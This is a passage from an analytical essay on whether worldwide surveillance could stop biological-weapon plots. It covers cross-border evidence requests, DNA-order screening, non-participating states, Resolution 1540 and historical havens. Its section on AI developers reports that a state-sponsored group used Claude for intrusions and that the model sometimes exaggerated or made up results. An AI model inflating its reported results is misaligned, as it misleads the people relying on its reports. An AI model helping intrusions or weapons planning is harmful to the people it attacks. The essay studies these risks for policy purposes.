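6. Prosecutors need evidence that they can use in court, which secret intelligence often is not. The Castrop-Rauxel search is a reminder that police who move early may find little. If the suspects' messages are with a company in A, B also has to ask A for them.

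The hotline call in Cologne matters for the fourth step because it gave German officials their own reason to worry about the man, so they did not have to rely only on a foreign service's warning. A country with little domestic intelligence would have less to check such a warning against, and might reasonably hesitate to raid someone's home based on it.

### Requests for evidence

Governments traditionally obtain evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect it under the second country's law. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to respond. A year later the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention Committee found that replies normally took six to 24 months. These figures are old, and urgent requests can move faster, but Bostrom's five plotters need only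 about a year, so they could finish before an ordinary request is answered.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, is meant to speed up requests for electronic evidence across borders. At the end of 2025 it had about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not Russia, China or India. Parties keep contact points open day and night, and they can ask each other to make a company preserve data for at least 60 days while a formal request for it is on its way. These procedures cover electronic evidence of any crime, so they would apply to a pathogen plot. However, preservation doesn't give the requesting country access to the data, and a country may refuse a request that it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security.

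The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia and China but not the United States. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It would let states request electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Human rights groups object that governments could use it to pursue their critics. A state could refuse a request on grounds of sovereignty or security, so the treaty would make it easier to ask a reluctant government for evidence but would not force that government to provide it.

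The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets investigators seek data across borders without going through a second government. American authorities can require companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if the servers are abroad. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities investigating serious crimes can send orders directly to American companies. Two such agreements were in force at the end of 2025, with Britain since October 2022 and with Australia since January 2024. Partners must satisfy the US government that they protect privacy and civil liberties, and they may not target Americans. The fastest route is therefore open to close allies with capable police, where a plot is already least likely to go unnoticed.

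### Monitoring through DNA suppliers

Some monitoring is tied to a product instead of a territory. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. It can refuse or report suspicious orders. This works even if the customer lives in a country that rejects surveillance, because the supplier does the checking.

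Much of the screening of gene synthesis orders is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common protocol, and the group has estimated that they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Under a 2024 American framework, scientists with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. At the end of 2025, neither country had a law requiring every supplier to screen every customer.

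If the consortium's estimate is right, about a fifth of capacity belongs to companies outside it. Some of them may screen carefully anyway, but the consortium's rules do not bind them. This weakness resembles displacement between countries, except that a customer could change suppliers without moving. A universal rule would need far fewer participants than mass surveillance, since there are many fewer DNA suppliers than people, and it would intrude only on those who order DNA.

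Refusing an order may delay or end a plot, but the police where the customer lives still have to find out who he is and whether he has other plans.

### Monitoring by AI developers

AI companies can similarly monitor customers who use a model through the company's own servers. Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, staff investigate suspicious accounts, and the company can close them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described one such investigation in November 2025. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days determining its extent. It attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

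According to Anthropic, the group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although the model sometimes exaggerated or made up results. Chinese officials rejected the accusation. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to check its account.

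If the account is accurate, Anthropic, a private company, was able to follow a foreign espionage operation through the operators' own instructions, which intelligence services can seldom do. It closed the accounts, notified affected organizations and shared its findings with the authorities. But it could not arrest the operators or stop them from switching to another model, and by its own account, the government with police power over them had sponsored them.

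A company may also know about an operation for some time before an affected country does. Anthropic published its account about two months after the first signs, though it had warned victims and authorities earlier. No general rule of international law requires a company to alert a foreign government. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers harm that has already happened and failures to control a model, so it usually wouldn't include a plot that a company detects and stops.

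This kind of monitoring depends on people using the company's servers. Some developers publish their models' files for anyone to download. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, the developer cannot see the conversation, close an account, or recall copies already downloaded. A company that hosts an open model for paying customers can still monitor them. For everyone else, the developer's main chance to prevent misuse comes before release, when it tests the model and decides whether to publish it. Caution over releases is therefore something like a weakest-link good, because a model that one developer publishes is soon available in every country.

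### The difference between seeing and stopping

The model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the later steps matter. With 95 percent coverage and a fifth of plotters relocating, the chance of at least one successful attack in 50 years was 71 percent. If monitored countries detected 90 percent of the plots outside their territory and every detection led to an arrest, the risk would fall to about 15 percent.

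But suppose four more steps have to succeed after detection: identifying the plotters, passing on the warning, persuading the local police to act, and arresting the plotters in time. The model excludes the trial because the plot has failed by then. If detection succeeds 90 percent of the time and each later step succeeds 80 percent of the time, only about 37 percent of the outside plots end in arrest, and the 50-year risk is 55 percent. Detecting every plot would lower the risk only to 53 percent. Keeping detection at 90 percent and raising each later step to 95 percent would lower the risk to 30 percent.

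Like the earlier figures, these are illustrative, and they are calculated as if the steps were independent, which they are not. Where two governments trust each other, as in the German cases, all four steps are likely to succeed. If B's government is hostile to A or is behind the plot, all four may fail, however much A can see. A could still warn its hospitals, tighten its border controls and start work on a vaccine, but the plotters would remain free to continue.

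## Countries that refuse or are unable to take part

A foreign warning achieves nothing if the government that receives it is behind the plot. But most countries that stayed out of a monitoring scheme would probably do so for other reasons. Some would object to mass surveillance on principle, and others could not afford it or would lack the officials to run it. Some would distrust whoever held the data, and some would leave the work to their neighbors. The reason matters because an offer that persuades one government may not persuade another.

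### Reasons for staying out

Germany has a firm objection of principle, based on its constitution. In 2010 its Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that made telecommunications companies store everyone's connection records for six months. The court did not forbid all such storage, but it held that the state may not record everything its citizens do, that this limit is part of Germany's constitutional identity, and that the country must defend it in international dealings. The records in that case did not include what people said, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon would record continuous sound and video. Money would not remove this objection, so a country like Germany could join only if the scheme accepted narrower measures, such as close monitoring of certain laboratories.

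Other countries can give a willing but poor government the equipment, trained staff and help drafting laws that it needs. Administrative reach is harder to provide. Donors can pay for sensors, but someone has to maintain them and respond to alerts, including in districts where the state has few officials.

Even allies distrust each other over data. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. One remedy is to limit what any single party can see or do. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and decision-makers receive only the information they need. A country might also keep its recordings at home and share only alerts. But a government that controls the recordings can also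 suppress an alert, so other countries can rely on it less as it keeps more control.

A free-riding country wants the protection but hopes that others will provide it. Free-riding makes little sense if one absent country ruins the protection for everyone, but a government may doubt that its own absence would matter. Other countries can agree to contribute only if it does too, pay it to join, or penalize it for staying out.

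Governments may also misstate their reasons, since claiming to lack money is less embarrassing than admitting indifference. Offering to pay the full cost is a useful test, because a government that lacks only money has no reason to refuse. The wrong remedy can make matters worse. Foreign-funded cameras may confirm a suspicious government's fears, and pressure on a government with too few officials may produce laws that nobody enforces.

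### What monitoring would cost each country

Bostrom asks what worldwide monitoring would cost if the price fell to $140 per person. The table applies that price to several countries, using rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| Country | Output per person | $140 as a share of output | National cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | 0.16% | $48 billion |
| Germany | $56,000 | 0.25% | $12 billion |
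| China | $13,300 | 1.1% | $197 billion |
| India | $2,700 | 5.2% | $203 billion |
| Pakistan | $1,500 | 9.3% | $35 billion |
| Malawi | $500 | 28% | $3 billion |
| World | $13,700 | 1.0% | $1.1 trillion |

The world average is close to Bostrom's figure, but the burden on Malawi is about 170 times that on the United States. Governments of very poor countries often collect no more than 15 percent of output in tax, so a cost of 28 percent of output would be nearly twice their tax revenue.

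Bostrom argues that at this price the system would plausibly save more than it cost, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That may be true in a rich country. A poor government spends far less than 28 percent of output on these services, so it could not recover the cost from them even if crime disappeared. The price might also differ in a poor country. Staff would cost less in Malawi, but tags that upload video all day need electricity and network coverage that many villages lack.

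Richer countries would therefore have to pay. Covering the poorest billion people would cost $140 billion a year, about two thirds of what the main donor governments spent on all foreign aid in 2024. High-income countries could afford this, since it is only about 0.2 percent of their output. They would also have a selfish reason to pay, because a plot in an unmonitored country could kill their citizens. But donors that pay for a surveillance system may expect access to its data, which would give the receiving country a new reason for distrust.

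In a footnote Bostrom mentions a cheaper version, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. If one Malawian in a hundred were on the list, the annual cost would fall to about $30 million, or 0.3 percent of output. The saving comes from not watching everyone else, including any plotter who had never attracted attention.

### The argument that a refusing state is delinquent

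A government that could monitor its people but declines to do so would in Bostrom's view be a "delinquent member of the international community", which is why he likens it to a failed state that shelters pirates. His argument has four premises:

1. A single malicious use of the technology could kill billions of people, most of them abroad.
2. Some people in the refusing country might use it that way, and the country's existing safeguards would not reliably stop them.
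3. Continuous surveillance, or something equally reliable, would stop them.
4. A state owes it to other countries to prevent such harm from its territory, even at a high cost to its own way of life.

He concludes that other states "certainly would have ground for complaint", but does not claim in this passage that they could invade. The first two premises come from his imagined biotechnology, so the argument concerns what countries would owe each other if that technology existed, and does not show that a country with strict privacy laws is delinquent today.

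The best argument for Bostrom's view is the size of the risk. If one person in a million would destroy civilization given the means, a country of 10 million people would have ten of them. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing a pathogen that killed a billion people, the expected toll would be 10 million deaths a year. Even if there were only a 1 percent chance that the technology was this easy to use, the expected toll would be 100,000 a year. Nearly all the victims would be foreigners, who had no vote on the privacy law that left them exposed. The country's government could not excuse itself by saying that it meant them no harm, just as it could not if it stored unguarded explosives beside a neighbor's town.

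A defender of the refusing state can answer that a state shelters attackers only if it knows about them. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not "allow knowingly" its territory to be used against the rights of others. It also held that controlling a territory does not by itself prove that a state knew what was happening there. A country without mass surveillance may contain no plotters, and if it learns of one it will arrest him. Bostrom can reply that this government has chosen not to know. But every government that requires a warrant for a search makes a similar choice, and the choice is reckless only if the danger is great enough.

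Surveillance also exposes other countries to risk, since it could strengthen the despots Bostrom himself warns about. A free country outside the system could offer refuge to dissidents and show people elsewhere that another way of life is possible. Countries that accept surveillance can also endanger foreigners in other ways. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result that others turn into a method of mass destruction. The country that allowed the publication might have done more to create the danger than the one that later refused to install cameras, yet the word "delinquent" applies only to the second.

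The pirate comparison therefore holds insofar as a country can endanger others without intending to, even if it has good institutions. But it misleads about blame, because a pirate haven has actual pirates, while a state that refuses to take part may or may not have plotters, and nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

### Who decides, and what else might be enough

Much of the argument depends on that probability, and governments would disagree about it. The 100,000 expected deaths in the example come from invented numbers, and someone could justify almost any demand with numbers like these. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have. A country asked to give up a constitutional right would reasonably want to see the evidence, but Bostrom notes that governments may be unable to explain a specific danger without spreading the knowledge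 that makes it possible.

The Security Council is the obvious body to decide whether a country's safeguards are inadequate, since it can declare a threat to international peace and bind every state. But each of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, including one about its own safeguards. Smaller countries might therefore see the process as the strongest states judging everyone else.

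Waiting for agreement is also risky. Bostrom writes that in a bad case the time between discovering a danger and needing full surveillance could be "as short as hours or days", while building the system would take years. He suggests that states could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. This might suit a country that objects to constant surveillance but would accept it in an emergency, particularly if governments agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify switching it on. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's objection that such a dormant system would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands.

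A state that refuses to take part could also try to meet the duty in another way, since Bostrom would accept any safeguard that is reliable enough. If the weapon required something scarce, the state could control access to it while respecting privacy. For example, it could ban private DNA synthesis machines, leave synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers, and vet everyone who works with dangerous organisms. These controls would affect thousands of people instead of the whole population. They would fail against a weapon that anyone could make from household materials, and Bostrom's case for surveillance is strongest for such weapons.

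The same standard has to apply to countries that install cameras. A monitored country that missed one plot in a hundred would also fail the test of near-perfect reliability, and nobody could measure whether laboratory controls worked better or worse than cameras against an attack that had never happened. If a refusing state adopts strong controls and explains why they should work, others may still think them inadequate, but that is a disagreement about evidence. "Delinquent" better describes a state that accepts the danger is real and still refuses every effective safeguard.

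### What Resolution 1540 requires

The nearest thing to an existing worldwide duty comes from *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004). A legal briefing from the think tank Chatham House explains that the Council declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, which allowed it to set binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. These rules apply even to countries that never joined the treaties against these weapons. The Council could agree on them partly because it narrowed their scope. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces how the text became a more focused code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept.

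Besides withholding support from non-state actors who seek these weapons, every government must:

- outlaw their efforts to make, acquire, move or use the weapons, including attempts, financing and other help;
- account for and secure related materials wherever people produce, use, store or transport them;
- police its borders against smuggling;
- control exports and shipments that pass through its territory, along with the financing of such trade, and punish violations.

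The laws and controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council did not define either word. This lets governments choose their own methods, as Bostrom's wording does, but the Council, unlike Bostrom, set no level of reliability.

Reporting is a weaker obligation than adopting the controls. The Council "decides" that states shall adopt the controls but only "calls upon" them to report what they have done or intend to do. A committee of all the Council's members reviews the reports with the help of independent experts and keeps a standard table for each country showing which measures are on record. The committee has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. The Council created it for no more than two years and has since extended its mandate to November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022).

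### How far countries have carried it out

The Council asked states for first reports within six months. In October 2025, 21 years after that deadline, the 1540 Committee (2025) said that 185 states had reported and eight still had not, although it had written to them again the month before. A report may describe only intentions, so filing one does not show that a state has a working system. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing on the Council's work, reported that 157 states had named an official as a point of contact by March 2026. The committee's last full review, in 2022, found significant progress, but in a United Nations statement of November 2025 the committee's chair still described full implementation as a long-term task.

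Nuclear and chemical controls can build on international inspectorates, but the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, has no formal verification system, as the nonprofit NTI notes. Biological material is also harder to account for, because someone can grow a large stock from a sample too small to be missed.

Criminal law has nevertheless improved. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023) found a marked increase in national laws against biological weapons over 18 years, coinciding with the resolution. The timing suggests the Council's demand helped, though the anthrax letters of 2001 had already given governments a reason to act. Passing a criminal law is also the easiest part of the duty. A parliament can do it in a year, but tracking dangerous organisms requires trained inspectors for as long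 as laboratories use those organisms.

Much of the remaining gap seems to come from limited capacity and attention. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws. In April 2026 Costa Rica, a stable democracy, held its second workshop on a national plan for the resolution, with German funding and more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. India trained officials from nine countries in February. Workshops and training suit willing countries, but UNODA calls the funding environment "increasingly constrained and competitive", and Council members acknowledged that developing countries often have limited access to technical help.

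This record suggests that a surveillance duty could be imposed quickly but take much longer to carry out. The Council bound every country with a single vote, without waiting for each to ratify a treaty, yet putting even these modest controls into practice has taken more than two decades. Bostrom expects that the destruction of several cities would create much stronger political will. It probably would, but Costa Rica's ministries would still need trained staff and working procedures.

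Distrust among the major powers also slows the work. When the Council held its annual briefing in March 2026, the committee had no chair because members had not agreed on who would lead the Council's committees. Only six of its nine expert posts were filled. According to What's In Blue, Russia wants the experts to work under the committee's strict direction, while the United States wants less oversight of them and has complained that one member's opposition kept them away from regional meetings. These governments would find it much harder to agree on who should control recordings of eight billion people.

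## Countries used as havens

Costa Rica has not finished carrying out Resolution 1540, but that does not make it a refuge for weapons plotters. There are four kinds of haven, depending on how the government behaves:

- The government helps. It gives a group money, weapons, papers or a place to work, as Libya did when it shipped arms and explosives to the Irish Republican Army in the 1980s.
- The government tolerates the group. It knows about the group and could act, but chooses not to. The Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden even after the UN Security Council demanded it in 1999.
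- The government cannot stop the group, because it does not control the territory. Iraq's government was in this position in Mosul after June 2014.
- The government does not look. It has capable police and firm control of its territory, but nobody has noticed what is going on. Australia was a haven of this kind in 1993.

A government breaks the *Corfu Channel* rule if it knowingly helps or tolerates a group, but not if it is unaware of the group. A warning may be enough to make an inattentive government act, but a government that is helping the group may pass the warning on to it. An inattentive government that ignores several credible warnings becomes one that tolerates the group.

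A haven mainly protects a group from arrest, which gives it time. A group that cannot get a material or ruins an experiment can try again, whereas in a country with alert police, one accident or odd purchase may end the plot. Some havens also offer space for tests and storage, and a few have equipment that a group can seize. Skilled staff and reliable supplies are harder to find, especially in poor or war-torn places, and specialists with good jobs elsewhere have little reason to move there.

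### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan

Two al-Qaeda leaders, Ayman al-Zawahiri and Muhammad Atef, started a biological weapons project in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, reconstructs its history. Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. The project's first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, traveled to Europe to look for a dangerous strain of anthrax and a vaccine. He reported that he had obtained neither and asked for more money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in a hospital laboratory in Kandahar.

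Taliban rule gave the project more than two years without police interference. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, found that the program used several sites in Afghanistan. Two of them had commercial equipment and specially trained operators.

American agencies had known since the late 1990s that al-Qaeda members were training in crude methods. They thought the group had probably acquired a small amount of one dangerous agent. They also knew of a facility that could have produced biological agents, but had no evidence that al-Qaeda was using it to do so. They judged correctly that al-Qaeda could not yet cause mass casualties with such weapons, but they missed the size of the biological program until the invasion of October 2001 gave them access to documents, prisoners and the sites. One counterterrorism official told the WMD Commission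 that without "a couple key pieces of paper" the agencies might still not have understood the program.

Accounts differ on how far the project got. Harmouch (2026) says in *The Washington Quarterly* that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains. Pita and Gunaratna say that Rauf failed and that Sufaat could have succeeded. The commission had reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of the agent, but it questioned whether the reports were reliable. None of them says the group had a usable weapon.

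The invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the Kandahar laboratory. Sufaat went to Karachi and then to Indonesia, where he asked a colleague's relative, who worked at a microbiology institute, to help him start again. The man refused, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

### Aum Shinrikyo in Western Australia

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Two years earlier, three members had flown to Perth, Australia, to look for remote land. The cult used a front company to buy Banjawarn, a 500,000-acre sheep farm about 375 miles from the city, for about $400,000. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) describes what happened next, based largely on Australian police documents.

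The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, arrived in September 1993 with 24 followers and so much luggage that they paid more than $20,000 in excess baggage fees. This made customs officers suspicious, so they searched the whole group and seized dangerous chemicals, some in containers marked as hand soap. Two members pleaded guilty to carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft and paid fines of about $1,750 each. The cult then bought replacements from Australian wholesalers through its real estate agent and its geologist, and set up a laboratory on the farm.

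The following month, the immigration department refused visas to Asahara and 16 others based on police information. It granted visas to two other members, who stayed until April 1994. Officials from the state's pastoral board inspected the farm during this period, but they were concerned with its sheep and wells. They found the wells in poor condition and made the cult hire an Australian manager.

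No authority had closed the site when the cult sold it at a loss in July 1994, a month after a sarin attack in the Japanese city of Matsumoto. Police searched it only after the Tokyo attack, when the new owners reported finding chemicals and papers in Japanese. About 29 sheep had died there, and tests found traces left by sarin in the soil and in wool from dead sheep.

The farm was large enough for the cult to test a nerve agent on animals with no neighbors close enough to notice. Australian officials each responded sensibly to what they saw, but nobody connected the seized chemicals, the refused visas and the remote property in time. A general system of home monitoring might have made that connection, but so might an ordinary police visit in October 1993.

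### Islamic State in Mosul

When Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, it gained a university with laboratories, specialized equipment and stores of chemicals. The group's scientists used these to make chemical weapons and tested toxic substances on prisoners, according to *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a summary by UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes. On 8 March 2016 the group fired at least 27 rockets filled with sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin, at the town of Taza Khurmatu. Two children died and thousands of residents sought treatment. UNITAD lists at least 12 other possible attacks in Iraq and four attempts in Baghdad that the authorities may have stopped.

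Other governments knew about the weapons while Islamic State was still using them. American forces captured a leader of the chemical program in February 2016, a month before the attack on Taza Khurmatu, and coalition aircraft bombed suspected sites. That November the United Nations cited reports of large stocks of chemicals in Mosul, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*. But no police force could enter the city to make arrests. Iraqi troops retook the university in mid-January 2017, according to Al-Mashareq (2021), and the rest of the city by July.

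A fuller account came years later, when the UN team gave Iraq's judiciary a confidential report in October 2023. Data from ISIL's electronic devices had led the team to open its inquiry, the Arms Control Association reported. The team's head said that courts had rarely, if ever, tried anyone for using chemical weapons on behalf of a non-state group, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*.

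Mosul is the worst of these cases because the haven included a working scientific institution. Even so, the group made chemical weapons of a kind used in the First World War. There is no sign that it produced anything that could spread from person to person.

### The Khan network's workshops

A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory, built a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with technology for making nuclear material. His customers were governments, but he relied on private firms in countries that had no part in the project. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, a factory outside Kuala Lumpur made precision parts under a contract arranged by Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir and shipped them to a company in Dubai. The factory's managers said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Other equipment came from workshops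 in Turkey and South Africa, and front companies in Dubai concealed its destination.

These countries had competent machinists, modern tools and dependable shipping, none of which al-Qaeda could find in Kandahar. The network did not need to hide the workshops, because the individual parts looked like ordinary industrial goods and officials seldom asked who would eventually use them. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on exports of such goods until 2010.

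American and British intelligence had watched the network for several years. George Tenet, the CIA's director, said in 2004 that his agency had penetrated it. They could learn more by waiting than by making early arrests, but Libya kept receiving equipment while they waited. In October 2003 the two governments had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way to Libya, and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya renounced its weapons program that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and was pardoned the next day.

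### Whether monitoring drives activity abroad

None of these groups was escaping mass surveillance, because no country had introduced it. The four cases therefore do not show how many plotters would move if their own country did. Displacement can be measured better for tax evasion, because banks report how much foreigners deposit and where those depositors live.

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, examined where the money went. They had confidential quarterly data on 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositors' country, so they could see, for example, what French residents held in Switzerland. They compared pairs of countries that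 signed a treaty with pairs that did not, using the equation

log D(i, j, q) = α + βS(i, j, q) + γ(i, j) + θ(q) + ε(i, j, q)

D is the amount residents of country *i* hold in deposits in haven *j* in quarter *q*. S is 1 if the two have a treaty and 0 otherwise. The term γ accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, and θ accounts for anything that affects all pairs in the same quarter, such as a financial crisis. The constant is α, and ε is what remains unexplained. Among pairs of one haven and one ordinary country, the coefficient on S, β, was −0.1156, meaning a treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent.

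The figures include deposits of companies that were not evading tax. If evaders owned about half of the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22 percent. Little of this money seems to have returned to the owners' home countries, since total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Each further treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits in each haven by 1.2 percent, but only if the country had no treaty with that haven. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the international standard and its deposits grew by 60 percent, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15 percent.

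Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties. This supports the view that the treaties caused the fall. The evidence of relocation is weaker, because it disappeared when the analysis controlled for everything that changed from year to year in each country and each haven.

The 22 percent is close to the one-fifth assumed earlier for the share of plotters who relocate, but only by coincidence. It is based on dollars rather than people, and it reflects a response to weak monitoring. Under these treaties, a government had to name a suspect before it could ask about an account. The United States made only 894 such requests in five years, though a single Swiss bank had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Stricter monitoring could drive out more evaders, or persuade more to give up if they had nowhere else to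 go.

Later research suggests that people who hide money offshore give up more often when coverage is nearly complete. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a newer system, under which banks report foreigners' accounts automatically rather than on request, closed about 70 percent of the gap in tax collection caused by offshore accounts, mostly because people brought their money home. A revised version (Boas and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 participating countries, including all the large offshore centers. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) also found that transfers home to Norway increased.

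The 70 percent figure comes from Denmark, whose tax authority is well equipped to use the data. Both the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) and the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warn that other countries may gain less.

Some displacement continued under the automatic system. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) found that deposits in tax havens fell by 11.9 percent, but some money seemed to move to the United States, which had not joined. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025), in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, found that other owners switched to British property, which the reporting rules did not cover. The Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026) finds that Switzerland has lost part of its share of offshore wealth since 2006, while Asian centers,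 Britain and the United States have gained. Relocation may explain part of that change, but so may the growth of private wealth in Asia.

Tax havens also have a financial motive. A country that kept bank secrecy after its rivals gave it up could earn fees from those rivals' former customers. Few governments would expect to profit from attracting people who want to release a pathogen, particularly one that might kill their own citizens.

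### Ransomware groups in Russia

Ransomware criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Many work from Russia, and they often design their software to skip computers set to Russian. In May 2021 an attack by one group, DarkSide, led to the shutdown of a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Russian officials have shown that they can act against such groups when they want to. In January 2022, after months of American pressure, Russia's security service detained 14 people linked to another group, REvil. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In June 2025 a Russian court sentenced four of the REvil defendants to five years, then released them because of the time they had already spent in custody.

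Foreign police can partly disrupt groups that operate from a haven. In February 2024 officers from about ten countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. The United States later charged Dmitry Khoroshev, whom it identified as the leader, but he stayed in Russia, and LockBit was soon operating again on a smaller scale. Israel arrested an alleged LockBit developer who was living there and extradited him to the United States. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. The police campaign probably contributed to the fall, although victims had also become less willing to pay.

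These groups are a clear case of toleration, but they don't illustrate displacement well because most of their Russian members already lived in Russia and did not move there to escape foreign police. The model of remaining risk therefore counts them as attempts that begin in unmonitored territory. They also attack the same countries year after year, and their victims can restore files and improve their defenses between attacks. A haven that protected even one group capable of starting a pandemic would be far more dangerous.

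### Why laboratories are harder to move

A bank can send money abroad in minutes, and the money keeps its value. Malware is just as easy to copy, and its operators can work from an apartment and attack a hospital thousands of miles away. A laboratory is much harder to move, and some of its materials may be dangerous to transport or illegal to buy.

Moving a laboratory abroad can be awkward even for a rich group. When Aum set up in Australia, it lost its chemicals at the airport and then spent more than $800 on flights to fetch two small bottles worth $136 from the other side of the country. Sufaat had a harder time in Indonesia, because he needed another scientist's help and could not buy it. Designs, instructions and software can cross borders as easily as malware, so the difficulty of moving a laboratory provides less protection when people can do more of the work on a computer.

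### Protection and isolation

There is good evidence that havens make prevention harder. American intelligence agencies were watching al-Qaeda closely, yet they learned the extent of its biological program only after the United States invaded Afghanistan. They knew much more about the weapons work in Mosul, but ending it still took an army. Harmouch argues that the technical barriers that once confined weapons of mass destruction to states are eroding. If she is right, the time a haven provides will become more valuable to a group that can use it.

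The opposing view is that a haven isolates a group as well as protecting it. Pita and Gunaratna say that a group would need a team with several kinds of expertise to make a biological weapon, and that even the American and Soviet programs, with much larger staffs, ran into serious problems. They doubt that separate cells could assemble such a team, and they knew of no government that had given terrorists a biological weapon. A government that did so would risk massive retaliation if anyone discovered it.

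Aum is a difficult case for both views. It had money, technical equipment and a home country whose law on religious organizations limited official interference. It made sarin but failed with biology. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, studied the cult with Yuki, Hough, Sageman and others (2011) by interviewing and corresponding with its former leaders. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he concluded that chemistry was more accessible because a trained person can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Lack of skill therefore held Aum back more than the police did, but if it had acquired the skill, it would have had years to use it before the police intervened.

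Isolation helps explain al-Qaeda's weakness in Kandahar, but not all havens are isolated. Islamic State found scientists and laboratories in the city it captured, and Khan's associates placed orders in some of the world's busiest trading centers. A prosperous country that does not monitor for biological weapons work may therefore be a more worrying haven for it than a place like Kandahar.

### Whether AI assistance changes the balance

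A group in a haven could use an AI model in place of the expert it failed to recruit. Tests in 2025 suggested that models had much of the necessary knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) compared models and virologists on difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help.

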